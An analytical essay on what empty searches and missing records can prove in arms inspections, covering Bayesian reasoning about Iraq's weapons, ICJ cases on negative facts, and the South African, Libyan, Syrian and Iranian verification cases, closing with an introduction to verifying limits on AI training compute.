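If inspectors had any chance of finding Iraq's weapons, a search that found none is evidence that there were none, though it may be very weak evidence.

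Evidence from several weak searches can accumulate. After two empty searches, each with an independent 50% chance of success, a belief of 90% falls to 69%, and after four it falls to 36%. This happens only if each search has a new chance of finding the stock. Suppose that 270 of the 900 governments have put their weapons in private houses that no inspector will enter. However often the inspectors search everywhere else, those 270 remain alongside the 100 honest governments, so the belief cannot fall below 73%. The number of inspections therefore matters less than whether the later ones reached places that the earlier ones had missed.

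### What missing documents are worth

Missing papers are weak evidence that a government kept its weapons if secret destruction rarely leaves records. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that Iraq kept its weapons or destroyed them secretly, and that secret destruction leaves no papers 95% of the time. Among 1,000 governments matching these assumptions, 500 kept their weapons and so have no genuine papers recording their destruction. The other 500 destroyed their weapons, and 475 of those have no papers either. If a government cannot produce papers, the chance that it kept its weapons is therefore 500 in 975, or about 51%, which is about one percentage point higher than the inspector's initial estimate.

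Missing papers are much stronger evidence against a government that keeps careful records. If such a government documents destruction 90% of the time, only 50 of the 500 governments that destroyed their weapons have no papers. The 500 that kept their weapons have none either, so the chance that a government without papers kept its weapons is 500 in 550, or 91%.

The dispute over Iraq's missing documents was about how likely it was that anyone had written them. Butler thought in 1998 that relevant records must still exist, and some did. Suppose an inspector saw a 50% chance that Iraq still had the weapons, and thought that secret destruction would leave papers half the time. Finding no papers should have raised that estimate to 67%, which is a real change but far from proof.

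The absence of a document can be weak evidence even when its presence would settle the question. In the first example, a genuine record of destruction would have cleared a government completely, but only 25 governments in 1,000 could have produced one. An inspector who expects every honest government to have such a record will condemn nearly all of them.

### When finding nothing counts as proof of concealment

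A suspicious official can always say that the inspectors found nothing because Iraq had hidden its weapons well. This might be true, and an empty search can even make it more likely. In the earlier example, 900 governments have a stock. If 450 of them hid it badly, inspectors might find it 90% of the time, and if the other 450 hid it well, only 10% of the time. The governments where inspectors find nothing would then be 45 that hid their stock badly, 405 that hid it well and 100 that have none.

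Before the search, 45% of the governments had a well-hidden stock and 90% had a stock of some kind. Among those where inspectors found nothing, 74% have a well-hidden stock and 82% have a stock of some kind. An official who had warned about skilful concealment will feel vindicated, and in a sense he is, but he should be less confident than before the search that there are weapons. Inspectors are certain to find nothing where there are no weapons, and the chance that they find nothing where there are weapons cannot be higher, so an empty search cannot make the existence of a stock more likely.

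The suspicion becomes impossible to refute if the official changes his estimate of the inspectors' chances once he knows the result. Before the search, he says they have a good chance of finding the weapons. When they find nothing, he says they never had any chance, so his belief stays at 90%. Had they found something, he would have become certain. No inspection could then lower his belief, so there is little point in holding one. To avoid this, he has to estimate the inspectors' chances before the search and keep to that estimate afterward.

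An official could honestly have thought inspectors were unlikely to find a hidden stock of weapons in Iraq, since Iraqi security officers had kept truckloads of weapons papers hidden from them for four years. But an official who thought so should not also have expected inspections to clear Iraq's name.

### What inspectors found in 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left Iraq, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which summarises the commission's thirteenth quarterly report. Inspectors had never visited 88 of those sites before. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new to inspectors. Together, the two bodies carried out 968 inspections in sixteen weeks.

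Blix wrote in UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), which covers the period to the end of February, that inspectors had given no notice of any visit and had nearly always got in promptly. They had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew of visits in advance. A government that is warned can move its weapons, so an empty search then means little. Inspectors had collected more than 200 chemical and more than 100 biological samples and screened three quarters of them, and the results so far agreed with Iraq's declarations.

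Iraq had itself declared the most serious violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, and UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. The undeclared items inspectors found were minor and included 14 empty rocket warheads that could carry chemical agent, some modified fuel tanks, part of a cluster munition, and a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard gas. UNMOVIC thought the warheads dated from before 1990, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). Inspectors looked for the mobile biological weapons factories described in intelligence reports and found none.

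The warheads showed that Iraq's declaration was incomplete, whether somebody had hidden them or everyone had forgotten them. But their discovery also showed that inspectors could find small undeclared items in a large ammunition store, which is a reason to give more weight to the searches that found nothing.

Iraq also produced some positive evidence of destruction. It said that in 1991 it had destroyed and buried 157 R-400 bombs built to carry biological agents. Arms Control Today reports that UNSCOM excavated 24 of them years before the Iraqis dug up another 104 at the same site in early 2003, while inspectors watched, which left 29 unrecovered. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. Digging up the bombs was a much better way to prove an absence than letting inspectors search another empty building, because a bomb found destroyed cannot still be hidden elsewhere. UNMOVIC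 thought the excavation made some of Iraq's earlier statements more credible, but it could not tell from the bombs how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed.

Blix summed up the results on 5 June 2003 in a briefing to the UN Security Council (*4768th meeting*, 2003). Inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, and no significant quantities of banned items apart from the missiles. He said that the lack of finds could mean that Iraq had destroyed the items or concealed them effectively. This was correct, but it gives the impression that the inspections had provided no evidence either way. Finding so little should have made everyone at least somewhat less confident that Iraq had weapons.

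The inspections were strong evidence against renewed production but much weaker evidence against a hidden stock. Inspectors knew the main factories and had visited them without warning, taken samples, and used radar to look for underground structures. But inspectors had already been to nearly four fifths of UNMOVIC's sites before 1998, and a government with anthrax to hide would presumably have put it somewhere else. They had also obtained only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested, and had spoken to at most a handful of the people said to have taken part in the destruction of 1991. For a search that found nothing to lower a 90% belief in a hidden stock to 50%, inspectors would have needed an 89% chance of finding the stock if it existed. It is doubtful that their chance of finding ten cubic metres of anthrax was close to that.

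Inspectors had the best chance of finding hidden weapons when they followed intelligence, because it could lead them to places they hadn't thought of visiting. About a dozen governments had given UNMOVIC information by the end of February, and inspectors had used much of it. If they followed a lead and found nothing, that was reason to doubt both the source and the existence of the weapons, unless Iraq had had time to move them.

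The earlier inspections are little help in judging how good inspectors were at finding hidden weapons. Blix pointed out in June that nearly all the weapons destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision had been declared by Iraq or were at sites it had declared. This may be because UNSCOM was poor at finding hidden weapons, or because few were left to find after the summer of 1991.

### How British officials explained the lack of finds

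In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) assesses intelligence for ministers. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the JIC attributed the absence of evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment and to the difficulties everyone had expected the inspectors to face. The JIC consistently interpreted Iraq's actions as deceit, and officials dismissed Iraq's denials as further evidence of a strategy of denial.

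A government would have denied having banned weapons whether or not it had them, so Iraq's denial should not have counted as evidence either way. Treating it as a sign of guilt left Iraq unable to give any answer that would not be held against it.

The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the JIC nor the officials making policy ever identified and examined the hypothesis that Iraq might have no such weapons or programmes. This was a serious omission, because nobody can weigh evidence for a claim without asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. If the JIC had asked what inspectors would find in an Iraq with no stockpile, the answer would have been a few forgotten warheads, incomplete accounts and no weapons, which is roughly what they found.

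Ministers also set Iraq a test it was bound to fail. In May 2002 Straw announced revised estimates of the chemical and biological material that UNSCOM could not account for. They were extrapolations from UNSCOM's records, and officials had advised that it was "inherently difficult to arrive at precise figures", but the government increasingly used them as the benchmark for judging Iraq. In September it published a dossier that presented the JIC's view that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents. When the JIC assessed Iraq's declaration on 18 December, it judged it partly against the dossier. The Iraq Survey Group later found no credible evidence of such production, so an accurate declaration would have contradicted the dossier, and British officials would have read the contradiction as a lie.

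The JIC did not formally reassess its judgements on Iraq's weapons after 9 September 2002, which was more than two months before inspectors returned. The Iraq Inquiry says it should have, and that Blix's report of 7 March 2003 should certainly have prompted a review.

In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Policy Roundtable 1-1 (2016) on the Chilcot Inquiry*, a collection of essays by scholars on the Iraq Inquiry, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that reassessment became impossible once the government had used intelligence in public to win an argument at home. In the same collection Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a book on intelligence failures, writes that it is almost impossible not to judge a process partly by its outcome. If Saddam had had active weapons programmes, he writes, few people would have cared or even noticed that analysts had been too certain and had not examined their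 assumptions.

Jervis is probably right about what people would have noticed, but the analysts' failure to consider the alternative would have been a mistake even if the troops had found weapons in Iraq, because the analysts would have been right only by luck. A proper review in March 2003 might still have left the JIC thinking that Iraq probably had some weapons, though with less confidence than in the previous September. The criticism does not require the JIC to have concluded that Iraq was telling the truth.

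### Whether past deceit justified a high starting belief

Defenders of the British and American assessments can reply that Iraq had given good reason for suspicion. It had denied its biological weapons for four years and given false accounts of how it destroyed its missiles and warheads. The Security Council shared British officials' doubts, since it had kept passing resolutions that demanded Iraq's disarmament. A person who knew all this in the autumn of 2002 could reasonably have been 90% confident that Iraq had banned weapons.

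That is a good argument for starting at 90%, as the main example above does, but not for staying there after searches find nothing. As the table shows, someone who started 99% confident should still have been 50% confident after a search with a 99% chance of detecting any weapons found none. Starting with that much confidence need not be irrational, but those who did should have admitted that almost no inspection could change their minds. They could hardly then offer the inspections as Iraq's final opportunity to clear itself.

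An official could properly use Iraq's record to judge both how likely Iraq was to have weapons and how well it could hide them. But he had to make both judgements before the inspections began. If he cited the record again each time the inspectors found nothing, he was counting the same evidence twice.

Iraq's deceit was also weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed, because Iraqi officials had other reasons to lie, including fear of Saddam and of the consequences of an admission. The Iraq Inquiry found that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had relied heavily on Iraq's past behaviour to judge what it was doing now. The committee never considered whether Saddam had changed his position once he faced invasion.

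A single probability for "weapons of mass destruction" also combines claims that Iraq's history supported to different degrees. That history was an excellent reason to expect another incomplete declaration, which Iraq did submit. It was some reason to suspect that old anthrax remained, but a much weaker reason to believe that factories were producing new weapons in 2002, since that depended on what Iraq had done after most of its known lies. An official could have started at 99% for an incomplete declaration and well below 50% for new production.

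### How courts deal with negative facts

Lawyers call a demand for proof that nobody can reasonably meet a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. Medieval jurists used the term for proof of ownership. A man claiming a field had to show that the seller had owned it, that the seller before him had owned it, and so on back to the first owner. The usual solution was to treat the man as the owner if he could show instead that he had possessed the field openly for long enough. Lawyers now also use the term for proving a negative, and courts have found similar ways around that difficulty.

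The International Court of Justice considered the problem in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010). Diallo was a Guinean businessman whom Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, arrested in November 1995 and expelled in January 1996. Guinea complained that the authorities had denied him procedures he was entitled to. A party that alleges a fact must normally prove it, but the judges said they could not generally require Guinea to prove that officials had failed to follow a procedure, because officials who have followed one can usually produce documents to show it.

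The judges added that a court cannot always infer from missing papers that officials neglected their duty, because only some duties normally produce written documents. A court must also consider how much time has passed. The judges concluded that, for facts like these, "neither party is alone in bearing the burden of proof".

The judges then applied this to Diallo's detention. Congo had one paper recording his imprisonment on 5 November and another recording his release on 10 January. It claimed that it had released him on 7 November and rearrested him about eight weeks later, but it had no papers or other evidence for either event. The judges found this "hardly comprehensible" and concluded that he had spent all 66 days in detention. The lack of papers was strong evidence because the same officials had produced such papers at the start and end of the period.

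Congo pointed out that Diallo had written to the prime minister on 30 November without mentioning that he was in prison. The judges gave this little weight, because detainees could send letters and he might have written the same one from a cell. But they also did not accept Guinea's claims that guards had threatened to kill Diallo and that Congo had arrested him again on 14 January, because Guinea had no evidence for them.

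Applied to Iraq, the judges' reasoning in *Diallo* separates two questions that Council members tended to treat as one. Iraq had accepted a duty to destroy its weapons under international supervision, which normally produces a written record. The lack of a record therefore showed that Iraq had broken that duty, as Iraq admitted, but not that it had kept the weapons, because secret destruction does not normally produce a record that officials can later show to inspectors, and by 2003 nearly twelve years had passed.

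In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had to prove that Albania had known about the mines. The International Court of Justice held that a state's control of its territory neither shifts the burden of proof to that state nor shows that it knew what was happening there. But because such control often prevents the injured state from getting direct proof, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". The court also said that a state cannot answer a request for an explanation simply by claiming ignorance.

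On this basis the judges rejected Britain's claim that Albania had arranged for Yugoslav ships to lay the mines. A witness said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but this did not prove that those ships had laid them off Albania, and the judges wanted more certainty for so grave a charge. They did accept that Albania had known about the minelaying. It had watched the channel closely, and once it knew of the minefield it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines. A government that discovers that strangers have mined its waters would normally object and investigate, so Albania's silence about the mines was evidence that it had known.

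The Security Council was not a court, and neither judgment bound it in 2003. By the standard in *Corfu Channel*, though, the gaps in Iraq's accounts were not enough to infer that it had weapons, because secret destruction was a reasonable explanation for the gaps. The argument for relaxing the rules of evidence was also weaker for Iraq than for Albania, since inspectors could enter any site they chose, but it still had some force because Iraq controlled the witnesses.

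The judges in *Corfu Channel* also investigated how likely Albanian lookouts were to have noticed ships laying mines. Their experts' first report was inconclusive, so they sent the experts to the coast to experiment. On a moonless night in January 1949, a small motor ship with no lights sailed past one of the lookout posts. The observers heard its engine from 1,800 metres away and could see the ship from up to about 1,900 metres. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore and taken at least two hours to lay the mines. The experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal watch must have noticed them.

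An inspection body could run a similar test by hiding dummy tanks at a few large sites and counting how many its teams find. This would measure the teams' chance of finding a tank at a site they search, but the body would still have to estimate the chance that they were searching the right sites.

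## Disarmament cases compared with Iraq's

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and destroyed most of the records before telling anyone. Iraq did much the same with its hidden weapons in 1991. The IAEA accepted South Africa's account within six months of hearing it, so secrecy and missing records cannot fully explain why nobody could confirm Iraq's denial that it still had banned weapons.

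### South Africa's secret dismantling

South Africa was free to build nuclear weapons because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise never to acquire them. By late 1989 it had six, plus the uranium core of a seventh. In early 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered technicians to dismantle them so that South Africa could join the treaty.

The most important part of each weapon was its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA defines this as uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7%, and an enrichment plant raises that share. By 6 September 1991, technicians had melted down the uranium from the weapons and returned all of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. Ten days later South Africa agreed to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material.

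South Africa declared the uranium to the IAEA that October but did not mention the weapons, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes. It was not obliged to mention them. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected South Africa, Iraq and Libya for the IAEA, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agreement did not require a state to explain where its material came from or what it was for.

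South African officials were also less than candid with inspectors. In 1992 a team asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where officials told them that a large metal building was a store and workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence of nuclear tests at the site and did not mention the two shafts that South Africa had dug there for such tests.

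De Klerk disclosed South Africa's former weapons programme on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy its documents, and they finished the day before his speech. This removed much of the evidence that other countries could have used to check his account.

African officials discussed the announcement nine days later at a workshop in Harare. In its report on the meeting, PPNN (1993), a programme that studied nuclear non-proliferation, warned that it would be hard to convince other states "of a negative", that South Africa had no weapons capability left. It thought South Africa might have done better to let outsiders verify the dismantling. The South Africans replied that this could have spread knowledge of how to build a bomb. PPNN still found South Africa's account believable, mainly because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without suitable uranium or plutonium, even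 if they have kept other parts or drawings.

### How the IAEA checked the uranium

Inspectors could therefore concentrate on whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. They tried two methods. The first was a material balance for uranium-235. Enrichment sorts uranium atoms but does not create or destroy them, so the uranium-235 that enters a plant must leave it in the enriched product or the depleted waste, apart from any losses or material still in the equipment. Without those losses,

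*Ff* = *Pp* + *Tt*,

where *F*, *P* and *T* are the weights of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and *f*, *p* and *t* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each.

In South Africa, managers saw little financial value in depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, and had no formal programme for checking their measurements of it. This weakened the country's uranium accounts, because a small measurement error can make enriched uranium seem to be missing when nobody has taken any. As an invented example, suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. It makes 4.58 kilograms of product enriched to 90%, containing 4.12 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 2.99 kilograms are in the waste, where they make up 0.3% of the weight. If the plant measures that share as 0.27%, it will record only 2.69 kilograms in the waste, and 0.3 kilograms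 will seem to be missing. That is about 7% of the uranium-235 in the product, so a plant that had made 400 kilograms of enriched uranium would appear to have lost nearly 30 kilograms of it.

In 1992 the team found "apparent discrepancies" in the balances for both South African enrichment plants. The smaller one, the pilot plant, had made the uranium for the weapons.

The second method was to work out how much the pilot plant could have produced. South Africa had to keep its records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s, and the IAEA wrote that "fortunately" nobody had destroyed them. They included registers of feed and product, logs of which equipment was running, and figures for electricity use since 1980. The team could see, for example, that technical problems had stopped production from August 1979 to July 1981. Inspectors sampled the records at random and looked closely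 at periods when output had changed.

One member of the team describes this work in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American nuclear laboratory. He thought the uranium-235 balance was hopeless because almost all the material had gone into waste that the South Africans hauled away. Instead, he reconstructed fifteen years of operation, estimated the losses, and stated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could reasonably have made. He learned how much South Africa had declared only after giving his estimate.

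Keeping the declared figure from the analyst was an important precaution because the plant had lost uranium through unusual chemical reactions, and he had to estimate how much. If he had known the figure, he could have adjusted that estimate, perhaps without noticing, until his result matched it. He also needed help from the scientists who had struggled with those reactions, and said the team would have had no chance without it.

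The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that by September of that year, further interviews and a closer study of particular periods had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant, to a level consistent with the normal uncertainty in such records. The agency also found that the declared amount matched what the plant could have produced. It did not state the size of the discrepancy, so readers had to trust the team's judgement. The larger plant still had an apparent discrepancy, but the agency gave this lower priority because that plant was designed to make uranium for power stations, not weapons.

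Inspectors also traced the uranium through the weapons programme. The AEC and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the weapons, each had records of the transfers of highly enriched uranium between them, and an audit indicated that all of it had come back. Records of the other parts were worse. The team compared brief handwritten lists of components taken from the finished weapons with logbooks from the weapons' construction, but there were no such lists for the first device.

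South Africa also had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices. Its officials explained that they had thought of the uranium as ordinary metal. The IAEA accepted this explanation and said it had no indication that substantial amounts were unaccounted for.

### Why the IAEA tolerated the remainder

The IAEA had good technical reasons to accept the result. Two largely separate methods agreed, the known weakness in the measurements could explain the remaining difference, and the material with no records could not be made into a bomb without further enrichment. South Africa had also helped a great deal, opening every site the team asked to visit and issuing a standing invitation to return.

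South Africa's cooperation had limits, however. Kelley says that it barred questions about its weapons programme's foreign suppliers and about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the weapons. In 1992 it had already withheld shipping documents for imported uranium to protect the sellers. Inspectors considered these restrictions reasonable and worked around them. UNMOVIC also asked Iraq to name its suppliers, but Iraq could hardly have expected inspectors to be as understanding if it refused.

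South Africa's motives made concealment seem unlikely from the start. Its government was negotiating an end to apartheid and wanted normal relations with its neighbours, and PPNN saw no logical reason for it to hold uranium back. Many people judging Iraq, however, began by thinking concealment nearly certain. The two countries' histories partly justified these different assumptions, but the difference means that South Africa's success does not show that the same evidence would have cleared Iraq.

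The IAEA could take its time in South Africa because nobody was threatening to invade if questions about the country's nuclear material remained unresolved. The agency finished checking the initial declaration in 1995, according to Kelley, but did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010. Work on the contents of some waste drums continued until 2012. During this time, South Africa retained hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium, which remained subject to inspection.

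Even a complete account of South Africa's uranium would not have revealed its biological weapons. Heinonen (2016) notes in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* that the country developed them in the 1980s, in violation of a treaty it had ratified in 1975.

The IAEA's check would now be hard to repeat. In 1993 its team advised South Africa to keep the remaining weapons archive for three months and then destroy it, to protect design secrets. Kelley reports that the agency later lost its files on the inspectors' daily work, and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. VERTIC (2021), an organisation that studies verification, describes the South African check as the only practical attempt to establish how much weapons material an uninspected enrichment programme had made.

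### The IAEA's nuclear findings in Iraq

Iraq's government was much less helpful to inspectors at the start. Its first nuclear declaration, in 1991, was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. Over the next few years inspectors found tonnes of undeclared uranium and several secret plants. By the end of 1992 they had destroyed most of the nuclear facilities and had removed, destroyed or accounted for the highly enriched uranium. When they returned ten years later, they mainly had to determine whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

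The best-known evidence that it had was aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. American officials said the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. According to Kelley, who was then helping to direct the inspections, the Iraqi company that had ordered the tubes showed inspectors all its tenders and the replies. The specifications matched the casing of an Italian rocket exactly and were unsuitable for centrifuges. The tubes were also much cheaper than American officials had claimed.

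In early 2003 inspectors searched a series of Baghdad trading companies for purchases that the American press had called suspicious. French specialists made two exact copies of each computer drive. The inspectors took one and left the other with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal, so that either side could detect changes to the data. The team found the purchases but no nuclear-related transaction. Some magnets supposedly for centrifuges, for example, were for loudspeakers.

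These records were good evidence because clerks had made them for ordinary business, and Kelley says the Iraqis had not expected inspectors to check them. A nuclear programme would also have needed imports, so the lack of suspicious purchases was evidence that Iraq did not have one. UNMOVIC's chemical, biological and missile teams declined to join these searches, although some of their open questions concerned purchases abroad. The threat of war ended the searches in early March.

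The IAEA also had evidence that did not depend on Iraqi honesty. It sampled waterways for traces of secret plutonium production and found none. Some early samples had become contaminated in the IAEA's own hands and led it to accuse Iraq wrongly. But by 7 March 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, inspectors had searched the old sites, followed up the specific accusations and looked for by-products of new work.

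Kelley goes further and says that the IAEA had thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme. He was defending his own work, but the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed nearly all of the agency's findings. The accounts were still not perfect, because some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul in 2014, and the agency's safeguards department had apparently not known about them.

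### Why inspectors could account for uranium but not anthrax

Inspectors who know how much uranium a plant received can set a limit on how much it produced, because uranium does not multiply. But a small culture of anthrax bacteria can grow to thousands of litres if it has enough nutrients, which is why the estimates based on Iraq's fermenters and growth medium were so loose.

Highly enriched uranium is also very hard to get rid of. A government can melt it or dilute it with ordinary uranium, but the uranium-235 atoms remain for hundreds of millions of years. South Africa could therefore support its claim that it had no weapons left by handing over the uranium from inside them, which inspectors weighed and analysed. Iraq had killed its anthrax with chemicals and poured it on the ground, so it had nothing comparable to present.

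Producing enriched uranium is also easier to detect than producing biological agents. South Africa's enrichment plant needed a large building, a lot of electricity and many staff, all of which left records that nobody had created for inspectors. Iraq might have made its disputed anthrax in two weeks, in a plant that also made vaccines.

Inspectors can count uranium, but this advantage does not extend to the equipment used to enrich it. In the early 2000s a company in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya without attracting the IAEA's attention. The parts were ordinary metal and contained no uranium, so even a perfect count of uranium would not have revealed them.

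### Libya, Syria and Iran

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after Britain and others had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. It also handed over bomb drawings from Pakistan that Western intelligence agencies had not known about. Kelley and a French colleague visited about 20 sites, all within roughly 100 kilometres of Tripoli, to check whether Libya had tried to build a bomb. They spent about 30 working days on this between them and found that it had not.

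Their search left obvious gaps. Libya refused to show them financial records, apparently to hide corruption, and they could not rule out a second set of drawings. Kelley writes that it is impossible to know whether the documents were the only copies. The United States and Britain accepted the result anyway, and American teams removed the centrifuge equipment. Libya became less cooperative once sanctions ended.

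Syria's case shows that supervised destruction of chemical weapons does not prove that none remain. In 2013, after investigators had confirmed the use of chemical weapons in its civil war, Syria came under international pressure and joined the treaty that bans them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, found about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by mid-2014 international teams had dismantled every part of the arsenal they knew about. Iraq had avoided this kind of witnessed destruction in 1991.

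Chemical attacks in Syria continued. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for dropping chlorine from helicopters in 2014 and 2015, and for using the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The chlorine did not prove that Syria had kept a hidden stock, since factories and waterworks use it every day. The sarin was much stronger evidence, because Syria must have kept some, kept the means to make it, or started production again. Inspectors could verify the destruction of what Syria had declared, but not that the declaration was complete. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors promised to help the OPCW find and destroy whatever remained.

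Iran's case shows that even uranium can become hard to account for. Inspectors track nuclear material with seals, cameras and repeated measurements, and call the unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 broke that record. Inspectors knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had before the strikes, but could no longer say where it all was. If some of it is under rubble, Iran's failure to produce it is weak evidence of concealment. Refusing to let inspectors dig at a site they could safely reach would be much stronger evidence.

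Charles Duelfer, who had presented the Iraq Survey Group's findings to the Senate, wrote *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* before the fighting between the United States and Iran had ended. In it he considered whether the arrangements imposed on Iraq in 1991 could serve as a model. He expected any settlement to need intrusive inspections. He admired the powers that inspectors had in Iraq, but doubted that the Security Council would agree to such a system again. He also warned that credible accounting would be extraordinarily difficult after a war had left records, buildings and equipment destroyed, scattered or looted.

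Duelfer urged governments to consider immediately what result they would later accept. He admitted that he had no idea what outcome President Trump wanted. The Security Council had not decided what result it would accept in Iraq, and the inspectors' wide powers did not make up for that.

### Strong evidence and willing judges

The table compares the cases in which inspectors had reached a settled position or run out of time.

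| Case | Material that inspectors could count | Surviving records | Voluntary cooperation | Judges willing to accept a remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa, nuclear | Yes | Fifteen years of plant records, but few weapons documents | Extensive from 1993, with agreed limits | Yes |
| Iraq, nuclear | Yes | Many, including seized papers and company files | Very little until 1995, extensive in 2002–03 | The IAEA largely was, but the United States was not |
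| Iraq, anthrax | No | Very few | Late and partial | No |
| Libya, nuclear | Uranium and centrifuges, but not copies of drawings | Few | Good until sanctions ended | Yes |

The two Iraqi rows are the most informative because the government, period and Security Council were the same in both. Inspectors got much further with the nuclear programme, where they had material to count and better records. The government could also seem more cooperative on nuclear questions because it had more to show.

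How much doubt powerful states would accept depended on the evidence and also on what they wanted from the government concerned. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 working days in the field in Iraq between 1991 and 1995. In South Africa he needed about 30 to examine the weapons, though colleagues spent hundreds more on the uranium, and in Libya the weapons investigation took about 30. The United States accepted the Libyan result despite missing records and possible copies of the weapon drawings, but went to war with Iraq after a far more thorough search. Some of this difference was reasonable, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and Libya had volunteered its drawings.

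Four cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed. South Africa had every factor to some degree, so nobody can tell from its case alone whether it would have succeeded with the records but without the goodwill.

### How much the Iraqi inspections established

After the invasion, many people concluded that the inspectors had been right and the intelligence agencies wrong. Sceptics reply that this exaggerates what inspections can do. UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had no weapons left, and it took an occupying army to establish that there was no stockpile. Even a few missiles filled with anthrax or VX would have been enough to threaten Iraq's neighbours.

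Sceptics can also point out that the inspectors relied heavily on others. Kelley himself thinks the IAEA's team would almost certainly not have found Iraq's enrichment plants without satellite images and American experts. Iraq had also readmitted inspectors only under threat of invasion, and an inspection body cannot count on that kind of military pressure.

A 2021 article in The Conversation takes the opposite view, that the inspectors in Iraq showed disarmament can be verified "to a high degree of confidence". It argues that the Iraq Survey Group later validated their findings, and that cynicism about verification has damaged arms control since. Kelley, replying to the doubters, relies more on what inspectors knew at the time. They had checked particular accusations, such as the one about aluminium tubes, and shown them to be false. He complains that those who cast doubt on such results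 were often not there, but had better access to the media.

Kelley's defence is convincing for the nuclear programme, which he inspected. The broader claim is too strong, because UNMOVIC never had the evidence to rule out a stock of anthrax. In March 2003 it was reasonable to be highly confident about uranium and still have considerable doubt about anthrax. Arguments over whether "inspections worked" tend to obscure this difference.

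Kelley draws six lessons from the three countries he inspected. Nobody should destroy evidence before experts have analysed it. Inspectors should not give up rights they have been granted, because these are hard to recover. Teams need people with broad industrial experience and must protect secret information better. Some people may refuse to accept a successful disarmament. Inspectors are credible only if they act with integrity.

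He includes the inspectors' mistakes. In 1991 and 1992 they hurried to blow up Iraqi nuclear buildings because they feared having to leave soon. When they later asked what had happened in one of them, Iraqi officials answered that the inspectors must have known, since they had destroyed it. In Libya, he and his colleague visited a biological weapons plant and could say only that it was not nuclear. He also says there was truth in the spying allegations against UNSCOM, which let some missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their task, so Iraq's suspicion of inspectors was not always an excuse.

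His warning that some people may never accept the result also comes from experience. In 1992 informants claimed that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards. Inspectors had already accounted for the uranium Iraq had imported, and judged that Iraq had never learned to enrich its own. They declined to dig up unnamed cemeteries, and critics then cited the rumour as a lead that nobody had followed.

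## What would show that no prohibited AI training took place

Inspectors in Iraq could count uranium but not anthrax, and they got much further with the nuclear programme than with the biological one. Inspectors checking an agreement to limit artificial intelligence would face both kinds of problem. Developers need thousands of specialised computer chips to build a powerful AI model quickly, and inspectors can count chips. But the finished model is a computer file, which its owner can copy to a small drive and hide.

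### How a training run works

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In a training run, computers give the model an example, such as a sentence with the last word missing, measure how wrong its guess is, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Afterwards the developer can use the model to answer questions without changing its weights, which engineers call inference.

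Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and manufacturers design AI chips to do this quickly. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easy to confuse with speed. NVIDIA's H100, the chip that many proposals use as a yardstick, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, but chips rarely sustain their top speed because they spend time waiting for data. The total for a run is

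*C* = *N* × *r* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the number of operations each sustains per second, and *t* is the time in seconds. Twice as many chips can finish in half the time if they can exchange data fast enough.

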